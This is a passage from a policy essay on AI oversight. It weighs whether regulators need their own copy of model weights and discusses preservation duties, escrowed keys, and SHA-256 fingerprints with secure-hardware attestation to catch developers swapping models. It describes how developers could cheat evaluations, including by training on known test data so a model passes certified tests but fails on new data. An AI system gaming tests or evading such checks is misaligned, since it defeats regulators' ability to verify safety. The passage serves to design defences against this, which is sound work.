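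| Agency record under FOIA | Probably | Probably not | Probably not, if the custodian is independent |
| If the developer closes | The copy survives | Access may end | The copy survives |
| Main obstacle | Building a secure facility | Interfaces that allow thorough tests | Creating a body that both sides trust |

### When the developer refuses or closes

The best argument for giving a regulator its own copy is that a regulator should not depend on the developer it is checking. The developer could withdraw access halfway through an investigation, go bankrupt or show examiners a different model from the one it sells.

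Voluntary schemes have a problem: a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can refuse to take part, as Bucknall and colleagues point out. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, notes that the June 2026 US executive order does not specifically cover how the government might obtain a model from a developer that declines.

Having its own copy of the weights helps a regulator only if the developer cooperates at first and refuses later, because a developer that won't allow tests is unlikely to hand over its weights. The regulator's power comes from penalties, such as the EU's fines or the FDA's ability to keep a drug off the market. Either would work just as well if the regulator reviewed the weights where the developer keeps them.

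Bankruptcy is a stronger reason for a regulator to keep a copy. A failed developer may dismiss its engineers and stop paying for its servers while customers or thieves still run its model elsewhere. Officials might then urgently need to study the model and would no longer be able to do so at the company.

A duty to preserve the model would meet most of this need. The duty could require the developer to keep an encrypted copy for a fixed period, with the software needed to run it, and to pay for the storage in advance. A separate body would hold the key and release it only under a court order. Neither the storage company nor the key holder could run the model alone.

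*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a related idea called model locking, in which chips encrypt the weights during training and an oversight body decides whether to release the key. Model locking is meant to control the release of new models, but the same method would let a regulator hold a key without holding the weights.

### Checking that the developer has not swapped models

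A developer has a motive to submit one model for safety testing and give customers another, because the version that performs best in the test may not be the one that customers like most. Keeping a copy of the weights only partly solves this problem, since the regulator can use it to confirm which model it tested but not which model the developer is running for customers.

A digital fingerprint of the weights can connect the two. A standard calculation called SHA-256 produces a 64-character code that changes if a single weight does, and nobody can work backwards from it to the weights. A regulator could use it as follows:

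1. Before it sees any test questions, the developer calculates the model's fingerprint and gives it to the regulator. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a similar step for companies that sell retraining, which would publish a fingerprint of their base model before signing a contract.
2. At the start of the test, secure hardware calculates the fingerprint again and stops if the two don't match. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the hardware then issues a signed statement that ties the fingerprint to the test result.
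3. After release, similar hardware on the developer's servers checks the model that customers use. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) calculates the fingerprint once at start-up and includes it in the signed record of each answer. The record also covers the fixed instructions that accompany the model, since different instructions can make the same weights behave differently.

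The regulator could keep the fingerprints in a public or confidential register. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose that governments collect descriptions of advanced models, such as their size and the computing power used in training. Their list does not include the weights. A fingerprint would add one line to each entry and reveal nothing about how the model works.

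A fingerprint can also raise false alarms. Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes the fingerprint even if the model behaves almost identically. *Attestable Audits* deals with this by having secure hardware compress the model and publish a signed record linking the fingerprints of the two versions.

A more serious weakness is that someone has to trust the hardware. A developer that controls the calculation can report the approved fingerprint while running another model. *Frontier AI Auditing* judged in January 2026 that checks strong enough to defeat a determined and well-funded cheat were not yet feasible, but suggested they might be by late 2027.

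In the meantime, a regulator could compare the answers the developer's customers receive with answers from the approved model. Rinberg and colleagues describe a related method that can detect a heavily compressed model from 300 tokens (words or parts of words) of output. The comparison needs a trusted copy of the approved model, but this copy can stay at the developer's site under the regulator's seal. Mathematical proofs that a particular model produced an answer would give more certainty, but they are still far too slow. According to Rinberg and colleagues, they take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token, even for models much smaller than today's best.

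### A matching fingerprint does not prove that a model is safe

A developer could use the same model throughout and still cheat. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could happen in systems that use cryptography to prove that a hidden model has passed a test. A developer who knew the test data in advance could design training data to match it. The resulting model scored over 99% on the test but less than 30% on new examples of the same kind.

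The cryptography worked correctly in these attacks, and the developer never swapped the model. Six of the nine published systems the researchers examined were at least partly vulnerable. They propose testing the model on data independent of both the model and its training. The order of the steps above therefore matters, because the developer must commit to a model before it learns the questions. The regulator also needs new questions each time, since the developer may remember the old ones.

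Having its own copy of the weights would make it easier for a regulator to run new tests in secret, months after the original examination. But the regulator could do much the same at the developer's site if the developer had to preserve the tested version and readmit examiners at short notice.

### When a copy would still be justified

A regulator could still reasonably ask for its own copy in a few cases. Some tests use classified information that officials cannot put on a company's servers, and secure enclaves may not yet support those tests. Examiners may have evidence that a developer has tampered with earlier tests. A developer may also be close to collapse when no independent party holds a preserved copy.

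In those cases the regulator could borrow the safeguards that suit weights best. It could keep the copy for a named purpose and a fixed period, on isolated computers with a strict cap on outgoing data. An outside body could read the logs. The copy could stay encrypted except while examiners were using it. When the period ended, an independent key holder would destroy the key, making any overlooked encrypted copies useless. Destroying the key would not help if someone had already copied the unencrypted weights.
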